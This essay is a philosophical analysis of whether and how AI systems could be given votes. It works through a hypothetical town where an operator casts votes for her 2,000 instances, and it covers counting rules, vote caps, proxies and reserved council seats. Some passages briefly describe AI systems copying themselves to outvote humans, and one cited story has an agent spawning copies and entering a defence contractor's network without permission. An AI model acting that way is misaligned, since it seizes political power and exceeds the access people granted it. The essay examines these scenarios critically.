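The cost of running an instance depends on the model and how much work it does. Schwitzgebel (2023), making a different argument in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines an AI system that costs $10 a month to sustain. That figure is illustrative, not a market price, but it gives a sense of scale. Assume also that an instance must exist for a month before the election, that starting one costs nothing extra, and that it earns no money during that month.

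The operator's 2,000 instances would then cost $20,000. She needed only 1,001 to overturn a margin of 1,000, which would cost $10,010. Anyone who knows the real price per instance can multiply it by 1,001 instead. If each instance cost $100 a month, the bill would be $100,100, which a firm might still pay if it expected to make millions from a bigger data centre.

Assuming that the instances earn nothing probably overstates the cost of the votes. If the operator already runs 2,000 instances to answer customers' questions, her customers are paying for them and the votes cost her nothing extra. If the town only required an instance to exist on election day, she could start it in the morning and delete it at night.

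Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think it plausible that the computer hardware for a digital mind will cost far less than supporting a human brain and body. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that they offer little evidence for this. The objection matters less for elections than for their argument about sharing resources, because an instance that cost more than a person's food and rent could still be worth the money to someone who needed only a thousand votes.

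### Limits that only parents face

Even without a legal limit, most parents who vote for their children would gain only a few extra votes. Most households have only a few children, and pregnancy followed by years of expensive care is too much to take on for an extra vote. A child's vote would also be tied to the district where the child lives, while an operator could move her AI instances to rented computers in whichever district had the closest race, unless the law tied their residence to hers.

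Shulman and Bostrom imagine a world without these limits for humans, where people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. At one baby every five minutes, a parent would have 2,000 in just under a week. Shulman and Bostrom expect that societies would restrict reproduction, mainly because the babies would bankrupt any welfare system. But a town with such reactors would also have to stop letting parents vote on behalf of their children, even though every baby was undeniably human. Such proxy votes are workable partly because human biology limits how quickly people can have children, and a rule that gave operators the same votes for their AI systems would lack that limit.

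Children also grow up. The father of a six-year-old can vote on his behalf for twelve years at most, and after that the son may vote against him. An operator could keep her extra votes indefinitely. Even if the law gave each AI instance its own vote at a certain age, she could delete the instance before it reached that age and start a new copy, whose vote she would control. Shulman and Bostrom already expect economic pressure to erase older digital minds and replace them with newer editions that make more money on the same hardware. A voting age, though meant to free the instances, would give operators another reason to delete them, which would harm them if they had an interest in surviving.

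### What counts as one AI system?

The town also has to decide what it is counting. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The experts' median estimate was a 90 percent chance that computers capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. Someone confident of that could still have no idea how many such minds a data centre would contain.

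*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of counting AI systems with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model, send out a cluster of cheaper agents and coordinate with the smart speaker in his house. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because something in this chain used a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and every other system denies responsibility. Are the original agent and its seventeen copies one actor or eighteen? Should the cheaper agents count separately, or as tools of the others?

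AI systems could be counted by model, team, chip or instance. Suppose an operator runs 2,000 instances of one model on 500 computer chips, in 40 teams that each share one memory. Depending on the unit, the operator would be running 1, 40, 500 or 2,000 systems.

| One vote for each | Her extra votes | Votes for her candidate (50,500 on the other side) | How she could get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 49,501 | Retrain copies slightly and register each as a new model |
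| Instance | 2,000 | 51,500 | Start more instances |
| Continuous memory | 40 | 49,540 | Give every instance its own memory |
| Chip | 500 | 50,000 | Rent more chips until election day |

One vote per model seems safest, because operators would gain no votes by simply copying a model. But developers constantly produce new versions, so officials would have to decide how much retraining makes a different model. If almost any change counts, an operator can make 1,001 versions that differ only in their favourite colour and get a vote for each. If only a completely new model counts, a system that a million people have each trained for their own purposes gets one vote for all its versions, and somebody has to choose which operator casts it.

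Counting instances has some philosophical support. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) very tentatively suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once, other things being equal. If they are right and the program is conscious, the second instance adds something that matters. But instances are also the easiest unit to multiply, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge in an earlier paper that an exact copy may be the same person running twice rather than a new person.

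Continuous memory is closer to what makes someone the same person from one year to the next, but software can split and merge memories. Schwitzgebel imagines a being with a humanlike mind that is one individual on Monday, divides into a thousand on Tuesday, and recombines on Wednesday into one that remembers everything the thousand did. It would have a thousand votes in an election held on Tuesday. An operator could do something similar with her 40 teams by separating their memories before registration closed and combining them again afterwards.

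Giving operators one vote per chip would at least be simple, and it could appeal to someone who thinks votes should reflect how much a system experiences. A mind that runs ten times as fast lives through forty subjective years in a four-year term. A participant in *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion about democracy among human minds copied into software, asked whether such a mind should have ten votes. Another replied that if people can buy speed, this gives the rich more power. That objection seems decisive, because one vote per chip is close to a property qualification, even though operators wouldn't have to own the chips.

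Two more candidates come from work on legal responsibility. *How to Count AIs* would treat systems as one agent if they act together towards a coherent set of goals. Two identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrate the idea. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law must treat them as separate agents. If each is content as long as either succeeds, the law has to punish both, as though they were one. This test makes sense for punishment but not for elections, because nobody would make human twins share a vote just because they want the same things. Operators could also easily evade it by giving each instance a pointless goal of its own.

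*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) groups an agent with every other agent that acts under authority derived from it, and calls the group a "collection". If each collection had one vote, the seventeen copies and their original would count as a single voter. The operator could avoid this limit by starting each of her 2,000 instances herself, so that none derived its authority from another.

All of these rules use units that an operator can make, split or relabel. A census of humans can be inaccurate, but officials can't increase the number of people by choosing a convenient definition.

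### Elections that the highest bidder wins

After the operator wins by 1,000 votes, a rival who wants to stop the data centre could start 1,001 instances and win the next election by one vote. She would then need only two more instances to win the one after that. Each side would have a reason to keep adding instances as long as victory was worth more to it than the next batch cost. If each side ended up with 200,000 instances, the town's 100,000 human voters would cast only a fifth of the votes. They would decide the outcome only when the two operators had spent about the same amount.

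Shulman and Bostrom foresaw this kind of contest. They write that if people could make exact duplicates of themselves, societies would probably change their constitutions so that elections did not depend on who could afford "the largest number of voting-clones". They argue that a restriction we would accept for people who could copy themselves may also be acceptable for digital minds that can.

Bostrom and Shulman go further in the 2023 paper. They write that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. If every mind had an equal vote and anyone could create as many minds as they could afford, people could buy votes by creating minds.

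A sceptic about AI interests can avoid this choice, because if AI systems aren't persons, a society that refuses them votes has not modified one person, one vote. The dilemma is serious for someone who thinks that some digital minds have as strong a claim to political equality as humans do, and it would remain even if no operator cheated. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would give control of the government, including taxes and property law, to whichever minds formed the majority, and that digital minds could become a majority within a human lifetime.

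The condition that the minds must "reliably support" a cause matters if each mind votes for itself, since a creator gains little from copies that may vote against her cause. When operators cast the votes, the condition is always met, because an instance that privately favoured the other candidate would still add one vote to its operator's side.

### Dividing one vote among the copies

As one remedy, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who duplicates herself might have to share her voting power with the copies. In the town, the operator would then share her single vote equally with her 2,000 instances, so each of the 2,001 would have about 0.0005 of a vote.

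With vote sharing, her shares add up to one vote even if she casts them all, and her candidate loses by 50,500 to 49,500, as if she had no instances. The total would still be one if she added another million instances, or if officials divided her vote among one model or 40 memories instead of 2,000 instances.

It also leaves the AI systems with almost no political weight. Suppose the instances could vote for themselves and all of them opposed the expansion. Together they would move 0.9995 of a vote from the operator's side to the other, making the result about 50,501 to 49,499. The two thousand instances combined would have slightly less weight in the town than one human neighbour. If the operator is a company, they would have none, because a company has no vote to share.

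Parents are in a similar position today. If a couple with three children vote with the whole family in mind, they are in effect sharing two votes among five people. Nussbaum objected to the same arrangement for disabled adults and their guardians. Someone who thinks parents need extra votes to represent their children can't easily say that an AI system is represented by a vote shared with its operator.

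Sharing a vote seems fairest in the case Shulman and Bostrom had in mind, where a person makes exact duplicates of herself. The duplicates start with her opinions, so giving each a full vote would multiply her influence over everybody else. The operator's instances are not copies of her. If the first instance got a vote and later copies had to share it, her candidate's total would be 49,501. That rule might seem more natural, but it is equivalent to one vote per model, and the operator could exploit it in the same way.

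A participant in *Ideas wanted* proposed making vote-sharing universal. Everyone who has a vote today would keep it, and whoever made a copy, "electronic or flesh", would divide their voting power with it. Total voting power would never change, so if copies kept their makers' opinions, elections would shift only when somebody changed their mind. The rule looks much worse when applied to human children, because most people would regard it as a punishment for having siblings. If a couple had three children, each of the five would have 0.4 of a vote once the children grew up, while the only child of another couple would have two-thirds.

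The same unfairness could affect digital minds that separate permanently. In Schwitzgebel's example, the being divides into a thousand again on Thursday, and 200 of those copies never rejoin the rest. They may live for decades with different friends and different politics, but a sharing rule would permanently give each of them a thousandth of a vote. They could regain a proper say only by merging back into the others, which, as Schwitzgebel points out, might resemble a death sentence. Giving every copy a full vote wouldn't work well either, because the being could divide tactically and elect whomever it liked.

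### Making copies wait

Another participant in *Ideas wanted* suggested giving new copies the vote only after a moderate period, so that they had time to diverge from the original. Children also wait to vote, and their parents may spend those eighteen years passing on their own values. A delay would at least stop people from copying themselves just before an election and merging again right after.

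The main objection is that the copies might never diverge from their originals. Developers could design minds that stay alike, and a group that stayed united would win more elections than one that split. Officials could test whether a copy had changed enough, but an operator could vary whatever the test measured without changing the copy's politics. One participant argued that if the government required copies to disagree with their originals, it might as well dispense with voting and set the policy itself.

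A long delay also wouldn't stop someone willing to wait. *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences* describes an AI system that makes 250 million copies of itself and waits eighteen years. By then it is old enough to run for president of the United States and its copies are old enough to vote, so it wins even if every human voter opposes it. The paper acknowledges that other AI systems might multiply to stop it, but humans would be an irrelevant minority either way.

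The law would also have to say whether an eighteen-year wait to vote is measured in calendar time or in the time the mind experiences. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds with abilities like ours could probably run at least thousands of times faster than human brains. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would experience eighteen years in less than a week. Using calendar time would close that loophole, but the mind would then experience 18,000 years before it could vote.

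When the operator casts the vote, it hardly matters whether her instances have developed opinions of their own, and a waiting period only makes the votes more expensive. At $10 a month each, keeping 2,000 instances would cost $240,000 for one year and $4.32 million for eighteen. This would restore some of the limit that the expense of raising children places on parents, though instances that earned enough to cover their fees would still cost her nothing. A waiting period would also roughly reverse Demeny voting, because the operator's power would begin when the instance reached the required age and would have no fixed end.

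### Limiting how many there are

Shulman and Bostrom also mention regulating reproduction, either by requiring prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs or by having the state issue permits under a quota. They were thinking of the cost of supporting new people, but either measure would also affect elections. A bond would work much like a higher price. At $5,000 per instance, the operator would tie up about $5 million for the 1,001 instances she needs, though she would presumably get most of it back if she looked after them.

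A quota could be much stricter. With a limit of five instances per person, the operator would need 200 accomplices, since 201 people with five instances each would have 1,005 extra votes. As with Britain's limit on proxies, any accomplice might expose her. But a quota per operator does less to stop a large, organised group, such as the employees of a company that rents out computers, and it gives no extra votes to people who run no AI systems. If the town sold permits, it would in effect be selling votes.

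The harshest objection in *Ideas wanted* is that quotas would create an underclass. Copies are useful workers, so people will make them whether or not the state allows it. If unlicensed copies have no rights, a society could end up with a huge majority who cannot vote. If they gain rights once they exist, the state will have to suppress illegal copying with great force. The participant who raised the objection compared this enforcement to copyright law, which has never stopped people from copying software.

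Bostrom and Shulman accept that enforcement would be intrusive. They think society would need to govern what happens on any hardware able to run such minds, including privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that searches a machine, reports any crime and then discards its other memories. Protecting elections alone would require less intrusion. An instance can't vote until somebody registers it, so officials could limit registrations without monitoring what else runs on private machines. This would protect the result but wouldn't improve the underclass's situation.

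Another idea in the discussion was to punish illegal copying by transferring the creator's property and legal rights to the copy. Other participants objected that a copied mind may not care which of its versions keeps the rights, and that a hundred clones would each have to live on a hundredth of the property. The first objection doesn't apply to the operator, who isn't a copy of her instances and would mind losing her property to them.

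Bostrom and Shulman would consider limiting the political power of the illegal copies themselves, even if they had the same moral status as other minds, because this would remove the incentive to create them. Although this seems hard on copies that did nothing wrong, those in the town would lose no power they controlled, because the operator was casting their votes.

Regulators could also limit which kinds of mind people may create. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility of minimum design standards for digital minds. Schwitzgebel discusses a stricter policy, developed with Garza, of not creating AI systems whose moral status would be unclear. If developers followed it, towns would never have to guess whether 2,000 instances deserved votes. But Schwitzgebel admits that the policy could block some of the most advanced AI projects for as long as scientists disagree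 about consciousness, and that it would require an unlikely degree of cooperation between companies and governments. It also would not solve the copying problem, because a system that everyone recognised as a person could still make a thousand copies of itself.

### Capping the AI vote

The town could limit the weight of each AI system's vote instead of the number of systems. Schwitzgebel considers giving each system a fraction of a vote equal to the chance that it is a person. At 15 percent, the operator's 2,000 instances would add 300 votes, and her candidate would still lose, by 50,500 to 49,800. But her candidate could win with 6,667 instances, which would cost $66,670 a month at $10 each. Like the three-fifths clause, the fraction reduces someone's extra power without changing who uses it. Schwitzgebel rejects the compromise for other reasons. If the systems are persons, it makes them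 second-class citizens, and if they aren't, enough of them could still "wreak havoc".

A cap on the total number of AI votes is more reliable. If the cap were 1 percent of the human vote, the town could have at most 1,000 AI votes. If all of them went to the losing candidate, the election would be tied at 50,500 votes each. With a cap of half a percent, the result would stand. In general, AI votes could change an election only if the human margin was no bigger than the cap, no matter how many instances anyone created.

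Operators would still compete for shares of the capped vote. Suppose the town has 10,000 instances, and the operator's 2,000 give her 200 of the 1,000 votes. If she starts another 10,000, she will have 12,000 of the 20,000 instances and 600 of the votes. The other operators' 8,000 instances will drop from 800 votes to 400, although nothing about those instances has changed. The cap raises the price of each extra vote from $10 to $250, but it protects human voters far better than it protects AI systems from each other's operators.

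Capping the systems' combined share of the vote is also the remedy that would look worst if they turned out to be our equals. One participant in *Ideas wanted* compared unlimited copying to an ethnic group that grows faster than its neighbours. A democracy could not decently limit such a group to 1 percent of the vote for ever. But no human group can add 10,000 adults in an afternoon, and by Shulman and Bostrom's test, people might well accept some limit on themselves if they could multiply that fast. Shulman and Bostrom defend a similar bargain over resources, in which humans would keep a guaranteed share however many digital minds there were.

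A cap limits how many votes the AI systems have, but it doesn't determine who casts them. If their operators do, the town gives as many as 1,000 extra votes to the residents who run the most instances.

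## Could someone other than the operator cast votes for AI systems?

Suppose the town with the data centre keeps its 2,000 AI votes but no longer lets operators cast them. As before, 50,500 people vote for the candidate who opposes the data centre's expansion, and 49,500 vote for her rival, whom the operator supports. Someone else now has to decide how to cast the AI votes.

Any arrangement has to meet two tests. The AI systems' interests must be able to change a result, because otherwise the votes give the systems no political weight. And the operator must not be able to add votes to her side by starting more instances, shaping what they say or choosing who votes for them. A stranger who votes for the systems may happen to honestly favour her candidate, but that gives her no more power than her neighbours have.

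Mirrored votes, assemblies drawn by lot and reserved seats come from published proposals about shareholders, future people or animals. Applying them to AI systems goes beyond those proposals, as do all the calculations about the town.

### Copying everyone else

Many Americans own shares through a broker and never tell the broker how to vote them. In 2026 the Texas Stock Exchange asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, to approve a rule for such shares. The general idea, described in *Texas Stock Exchange Proposes Mandatory “Mirror Voting” for Uninstructed Shares* (Dunshee, 2026), is to cast them for and against each proposal in the same proportion as the votes other shareholders cast.

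The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Texas Stock Exchange LLC; Order Instituting Proceedings* (2026) sets out the formula. For each proposal, a broker would calculate the percentage of its clients' instructed shares that went to each option, then divide the uninstructed shares the same way. It would round down and count any leftover shares as abstentions. If no client had sent instructions, it would count all the uninstructed shares as abstentions. The broker would have no discretion. As of 8 September 2026, the SEC had not decided whether to approve the rule.

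If the town copied its human voters in this way, the 2,000 AI votes would split 1,010 to 990, and the opponent of the expansion would win by 51,510 to 50,490. The winner can't change, because copying multiplies both candidates' totals by the same number, here 1.02. With a million instances the number would be 11, and she would still win. The operator therefore gains nothing, but the AI systems have no influence either, because the count would be the same whether the expansion helped or harmed them.

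Unlike the town, companies have a practical reason to mirror votes, because a shareholders' meeting needs a minimum number of shares present and mirrored shares count towards it. In December 2026 the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* cited research suggesting that about 3 percent of meetings would fall short if index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list, stayed away. The guidance confirms that a fund's adviser may agree with the client not to vote, and it also allows mirroring. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, described mirroring as "following the votes of the other shareholders rather than imposing its own view", according to Newsfile's *SEC Publishes Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities for Investment Advisers* (2026).

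In *Empirical Study of “Mirror Voting”*, Partnoy and Bishop (2025) simulated what would have happened between 2003 and 2024 if index funds had split their votes in the same proportions as other shareholders. Only 198 of 337,807 results (0.06 percent) would have changed, all of them cases in which the funds' own votes had decided the outcome. The study reports a much bigger effect if all institutional investors had voted as a block with the majority: 142,982 of 342,537 ballots in director elections would have turned out differently. This gap is puzzling because, when a simple majority decides between two options, siding with the majority of the other voters produces the same winner as copying their proportions. The gap must therefore come from other voting rules or from how the study counted results.

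Mirrored votes can matter when a proposal needs the support of more than half of everyone entitled to vote. The law professor Ann Lipton, whom Dunshee quotes, points out that shares nobody votes now count in effect as "no", and that mirroring would let the shareholders who do vote swing the result. Suppose the town needs yes votes from more than half of its registered voters to change its charter. Of 100,000 registered voters, 70,000 turn out and 49,800 vote yes, so the change fails. If the 2,000 instances were also on the register, the change would need 51,001 votes. But about 71 percent of the people who voted said yes, so mirroring would add 1,422 yes votes and the change would pass with 51,222. An operator who wanted the change would have gained by starting instances, even though nobody chose how they voted.

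The result also depends on whose votes officials copy. The Texas formula copies the votes of each broker's own clients, who may be few and unusual. New York State's pension fund objected that the rule would get around majority requirements when few shareholders had voted. If the town copied only the votes of the precinct next to the data centre, where 90 percent of voters want the jobs, the operator's candidate would receive 1,800 of the AI votes and win by 51,300 to 50,700. Mirroring is neutral only if officials copy the votes of the whole town and a simple majority decides.

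### Drawing lots

The town could instead draw 2,000 citizens at random and give each of them one AI vote to cast. If they all voted according to their own opinions, about 990 would choose the operator's candidate. That number would vary with who was drawn, but rarely by more than 45.

He needs at least 1,501 of the 2,000 AI votes to win, since 1,500 would leave the candidates tied at 51,000 each. So more than three quarters of the AI votes would have to go to a candidate whom slightly less than half of the town supports, which would practically never happen with a random sample of this size. AI interests can change this election only if many proxies vote against their own preferences, or if someone chooses proxies whose preferences are unlike the town's.

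Luck matters more when fewer citizens cast the votes. If one citizen cast all 2,000, the candidate who would otherwise lose would win nearly half the time, for reasons unrelated to AI systems. If ten citizens cast 200 each, he would win about one time in twenty. With 150 citizens, he would need 113 of them to vote for him, and luck would again be negligible.

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Luigi Zingales and colleagues for "investor assemblies", in which about 150 randomly selected shareholders would discuss the ethical trade-offs that companies face and write guidelines for fund managers. The members would act as trustees, with some independence from the shareholders they represent, and could hear experts before deciding. Fulay and colleagues worry that people who accept such an invitation may differ from those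 who refuse, and that powerful companies could capture the assembly. In a similar assembly of 150 in the town, about 74 members would favour the operator's candidate at the start, so she would have to win over 39 more. If the members' names were public, she would know whom to approach.

The members could also be asked to vote for what is good for the AI systems. In the Japanese student experiment, 73 percent of proxy ballots went to the option that was better for the absent person. If the expansion clearly benefited the AI systems and the same share of the town's proxies voted for it, the operator's candidate would get 1,460 votes and lose by 80. But the students knew exactly how much money each option paid the person they represented, and nobody could give the town's proxies a figure like that.

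### Who should hold the ballots?

A rule against operators is easy to write, but other people also profit from AI systems or can influence what happens to them.

| Possible proxy | What they could contribute | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knowledge of how it trained the systems | It votes for its own business wherever customers run its models |
| Staff of either company | Daily experience of the systems | Their jobs depend on an interested party |
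| Investors | Little beyond what the company tells them | Growth in the number of instances may make them richer |
| Users | Long conversations with the systems | They want service that is cheap and obedient |
| Public trustee | Time to investigate and a legal duty | Whoever makes the appointment may choose an ally |
| Citizens drawn by lot | No special stake, in most cases | They depend on experts, many of whom work for developers |

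The town could exclude operators, developers and their employees, by analogy with France's list of people who may not hold a protected adult's proxy. Investors are harder to exclude, because many small investors own companies through mutual funds and may not know which ones. Banning everyone with a pension would disqualify much of the town, so it would make more sense to exclude only people whose shares are worth more than a set limit, such as a month's pay. The town would also have to exclude rival firms, which could use the votes to damage a competitor.

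Barring users from serving on the panel could exclude most people with any experience of the systems. Users also have a milder conflict of interest than the operator. Somebody who uses an AI assistant to write letters would lose a little if a new law made it more expensive, whereas the operator might lose her business. Users who had become fond of a companion system would have the opposite bias, and a panel drawn by lot would include both kinds of user.

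A public trustee would work full time and could inspect the data centre. But 2,000 votes are valuable in a mayoral election, so the mayor must not appoint the person who casts them. Voters could elect the trustee, but they would probably split as they do for mayor, and the majority's candidate would then receive all 2,000 votes instead of 1,010. A judge or an assembly drawn by lot would be safer, though a judge may also owe the job to a politician.

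The law on investment advisers offers a model for the trustee's duties. The SEC guidance describes a duty of care, under which an adviser must understand a client's objectives reasonably well, investigate, and vote in the client's best interest. It also describes a duty of loyalty, which requires the adviser to disclose conflicts of interest and obtain the client's informed consent to them. The duty of care could apply to an AI system's trustee if it is possible to find out what is in the system's best interest. The duty of loyalty is harder to apply because it depends on the client being able to object, and a developer might have trained the system never to do so.

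Bostrom and Shulman propose a more modest representative. They write that at least the largest AI organisations should appoint somebody to work on the ethics of digital minds and represent the minds' interests as appropriate. The job could be part-time at first and later become better funded and more independent, with government regulation eventually. They don't suggest giving this person any votes. An employee can usefully tell an engineer that a training method looks cruel, but would be a poor choice to vote for AI systems because of the conflict of interest when a ballot affects the employer, such as one on whether it may build another data centre.

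### Wishes or interests?

A proxy with no stake in the result still has to know what to vote for. The proxy could ask the AI systems and vote as they answer, as a mandated proxy would.

Suppose the developer has trained its model to be enthusiastic about computing power, perhaps for an innocent reason such as renting out more computers. The proxy asks each of the 2,000 instances whom it prefers, and all of them name the operator's candidate. The proxy votes as instructed, and he wins by 51,500 to 50,500, the same result as when the operator cast the votes herself. If the operator and the developer are the same company, that company still controls the votes through the model's training, even though the proxy casts them.

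Interviewing the instances without the operator's instructions would remove some of her influence, but it would leave the developer's training in place. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a safeguard against harmful changes to digital minds, in which an earlier saved version of a mind observes the effects of a change and then approves or vetoes it. The town might do better to extend this idea to elections and let a proxy consult a version of the model from before the training that made it keen on computing power. This would work best for someone like Emma, the imaginary brain emulation, who had a recognisably human outlook before her company edited her goals. It would be harder with a language model, because the same developer made the earlier version, and a version from far enough back may have no settled wishes to consult.

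A more sophisticated proxy could try to predict what a system would want if it understood politics better. Fulay and colleagues propose a similar method for people. They would train an AI representative on an investor's stated preferences to predict how she would vote and, eventually, how she would vote if she had time to study each proposal. Researchers could check the predictions against votes that investors had actually cast. For the town's instances, they could check them only against further statements from the same trained model. Better information also wouldn't remove an installed desire for computing power, so a system that learned more about elections would still support the expansion, but with better reasons.

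Frustrating an installed wish might still be bad for the AI system, and Bostrom and Shulman don't think it generally wrong to design AI systems with particular motivations. But other people also have a claim to influence an election, and they lose influence to whoever wrote the wish. Bostrom and Shulman warn that even a very capable AI system's informed consent may fail to protect it if somebody engineered that consent, or if an unusually compliant system has copied itself many times. In the town, engineered consent would also harm the other voters.

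A proxy could instead cast a surrogate vote, ignoring what the systems say and voting for what is good for them. Training could then no longer affect the vote by changing what the systems say. But the proxy would need an account of the systems' interests. One proxy might support the expansion because it would let more instances exist. Another might oppose it because the new instances would go through training that could be painful. A third might abstain, thinking that nothing in the election affects the instances either way.

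Even careful trustees like these can struggle to tell what is good for an AI system, which Bostrom and Shulman say may differ greatly from what is good for a human. They find it easier to show that some systems behave as though they have preferences than to show whether their experiences are good or bad. Judging the experiences may require a "zero point" that separates happiness from suffering, and nobody knows where to put it. Preferences are therefore easier to document, but a developer can install them, so a trustee who falls back on them is again obeying the developer, though indirectly.

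The operator could also gain by influencing the town's official guidance on AI systems' interests. If the guidance treated every additional instance as a benefit to AI systems, a conscientious trustee would back expansion in every election. The operator would have 2,000 dependable votes and would only have to pay for some of the research behind the guidance. Researchers who are not paid by any AI company should therefore write it, although they would still need the developer's help to examine the systems.

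A trustee who votes on their own judgment of a system's interests may also override a view the system does hold. Suppose an instance repeatedly says it would prefer deletion to further retraining, but its trustee believes continued existence is good for it and votes to ban deletion. The trustee is right to disregard the statement if the developer trained the instance to make it, perhaps because storing old versions costs money. But if the statement expresses something the instance cares about, the trustee has overruled the only party who could report it. The trustee could have the same evidence in both cases.

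The two standards therefore fail in different ways, and I don't expect a mixture to remove both faults. But a cautious town could mirror votes by default and let a proxy vote differently only after publishing a reason based on evidence from outside the developer. Proxies would seldom have such a reason in a mayoral election, so nearly all their votes would be mirrored and the systems would have almost no influence. Proxies would have more to say about a law that deals directly with how people treat AI systems.

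### Voting only on how people treat AI systems

The town could limit AI votes to referendums on the treatment of AI systems, since a surrogate vote is easier to defend on a single question. This is also an extension, and one of Bostrom and Shulman's recommendations shows how it might work. They recommend that developers of the most advanced systems keep enough information to reconstruct each one later, ideally by storing the final state of every instance that ends. They suggest spending about 0.1 percent of the systems' running costs on this. In the 2023 paper, they proposed it as a voluntary step and thought it was too early to call for regulation.

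Suppose the town votes on making such storage compulsory. The operator pays $20,000 a month for her 2,000 instances, so storage would cost her about $20. Human voters oppose the proposal by 50,500 to 49,500, but independent proxies conclude that storage is in the systems' interest and cast all 2,000 votes for it. The proposal passes by 51,500 to 50,500. The systems' interests have changed the result, provided the proxies are right about them, and the operator has gained nothing. If she started another 10,000 instances, she would only add votes for a rule that costs her money.

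Of the ways to use AI votes in the town, this one comes closest to meeting both tests. It still needs a limit on the number of votes, since a campaigner for the rule could start instances to help it pass. Somebody must also decide which questions are about treatment. The operator might draft a proposal that every AI system must have enough computing power to finish its work. Proxies who have to vote for the systems' interests could hardly oppose it, even though it would in effect expand the data centre.

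A court could throw out such a proposal, but many honest proposals also combine the treatment of AI systems with other issues. A law that lets inspectors shut down a dangerous system affects both how people treat AI systems and whether people stay safe. A proxy whose only duty is to the system might vote against the law. Issue-limited votes would then have the most weight in the decisions where people have most reason to keep control. The town could exclude all safety questions, but a developer could describe almost any restriction on how it treats its systems, including a ban on painful training, as bad for safety.

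Most laws also come from elected representatives rather than referendums, and under this scheme AI votes would play no part in choosing those representatives. A council could put the storage rule to a referendum, lose, and then quietly cut the budget for enforcing it. Somebody inside the council would be better placed to notice this.

### Seats for future people and animals

Philosophers first developed the idea of such an insider to represent people who don't exist yet. In 1983 Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren complained that modern democracies had no special institution to protect future people's interests, and proposed giving future people representatives in the legislature. These representatives would help make laws, whereas Gustaf Arrhenius's "guardian angels" would vote in elections.

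Future people can't vote, so someone else has to elect representatives for them. The political theorist Andrew Dobson suggested in 1996 that the environmental movement should act as their electorate, arguing that its concerns are closest to theirs. Its members would elect candidates from their own ranks, who could propose bills and vote on them like any other legislator. Kristian Skagen Ekeli later proposed opening the election to all voters. In further work, he considered a method without reserved seats, in which a minority of ordinary legislators who thought a bill would seriously harm future people could delay it until after the next election or demand a referendum.

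Alasdair Cochrane has argued for legislators dedicated to representing animals. Robert Garner argues for including animals on the basis of the all-affected principle, since government decisions about farming and land affect them greatly. Animals can't choose their representatives, but on Dobson's model, members of animal protection groups might elect them.

His model gives campaigners an extra vote unless they give up their ordinary one, and an official has to decide who counts as a campaigner. A family that recycles but belongs to no organisation might reasonably ask why it has no say over the seats reserved for future generations. Opening the election to everyone removes that inequality, but people may then vote for their usual party, in which case the reserved seats would just add to the winning party's majority.

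People can also sincerely disagree about what future people need. Some environmentalists would build nuclear power stations for their sake, while others would close them. If a representative gets this wrong, the people who suffer can't vote her out, because they haven't been born. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, argues that the representation of future generations is likely to remain inadequate. Animals can't remove a representative either, but they already exist and can show distress, so she can learn something about how a law affects them.

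### A fixed number of seats for AI systems

Suppose the town council has 19 ordinary members and adds two seats for AI systems. An operator with 2,000 instances could start a million more and there would still be two seats. Nobody would have to decide whether to count models, memories or chips. Operators still compete for shares of the AI vote under a cap, but they would have nothing to compete for with seats unless they could influence who holds them.

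Councillors usually vote in public, so seats also avoid the secrecy that hides how a surrogate voted. If a representative for AI systems dined with the operator and voted the next day to weaken the storage rule, the local newspaper could report both.

If the ordinary members split 10 to 9, the two representatives could join the minority and turn its defeat into an 11 to 10 victory. When the margin was wider, they could still propose bills and argue for them. They might also trade votes, for example by supporting a new road in return for votes on AI welfare. Trading would extend their influence well beyond close decisions and give the operator more reason to want a sympathetic representative.

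Whether the operator gains would therefore depend on who elects the representatives. Under Dobson's approach, it might be an association for AI welfare. If the association had 3,000 members and charged $20 to join, the operator could outvote them by paying for 3,001 new members, at a total cost of $60,020. She would have to recruit real people, who might take her money and then vote as they pleased in a secret ballot, but she could start with her employees.

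If the whole town elected the two representatives and voted along its usual political lines, the side with 50.5 percent could win both seats. If the seats were allocated proportionally, each side would win one and the representatives' votes would cancel out, as mirrored votes do. An assembly of 150 citizens, drawn by lot after excluding people with a large stake in AI companies, seems more promising. It could question candidates about what they would do for AI systems and then choose two. The representatives would have to justify their votes to a new assembly every few years. This would limit the operator's influence, but it wouldn't make the representatives better informed about what the systems need.

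The number of seats would still be arbitrary. The town can divide its human population into districts of equal size, but it can't do the same for AI systems without a unit to count. Even one reserved seat on a council of 21 would have nearly 5 percent of the votes, as much as about 5,000 residents would have. A nonvoting seat would avoid this and still let its holder speak and propose bills. But public offices for future generations often have similar powers, and governments can ignore them.

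The systems might not have the same interests, either. If the town were home to both Emma and thousands of language-model instances, their shared representatives would have no obvious way to vote on a law that moved computing power from one to the other. Future people and animals also have conflicting interests, but their connection to a place is usually clearer. Most of a country's future inhabitants will live under its laws, and a cow lives in a particular field. A model could run in fifty towns on the same day and have two councillors in each, while an equally capable model had none because it ran in a data centre at sea.

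The town would also need a rule for what happens when the operators leave. If the seats are permanent, two councillors could go on voting on behalf of AI systems after the last system stops running. If the seats lapse when no AI system is running, a company that liked the current councillors could keep them in office by running a single instance.
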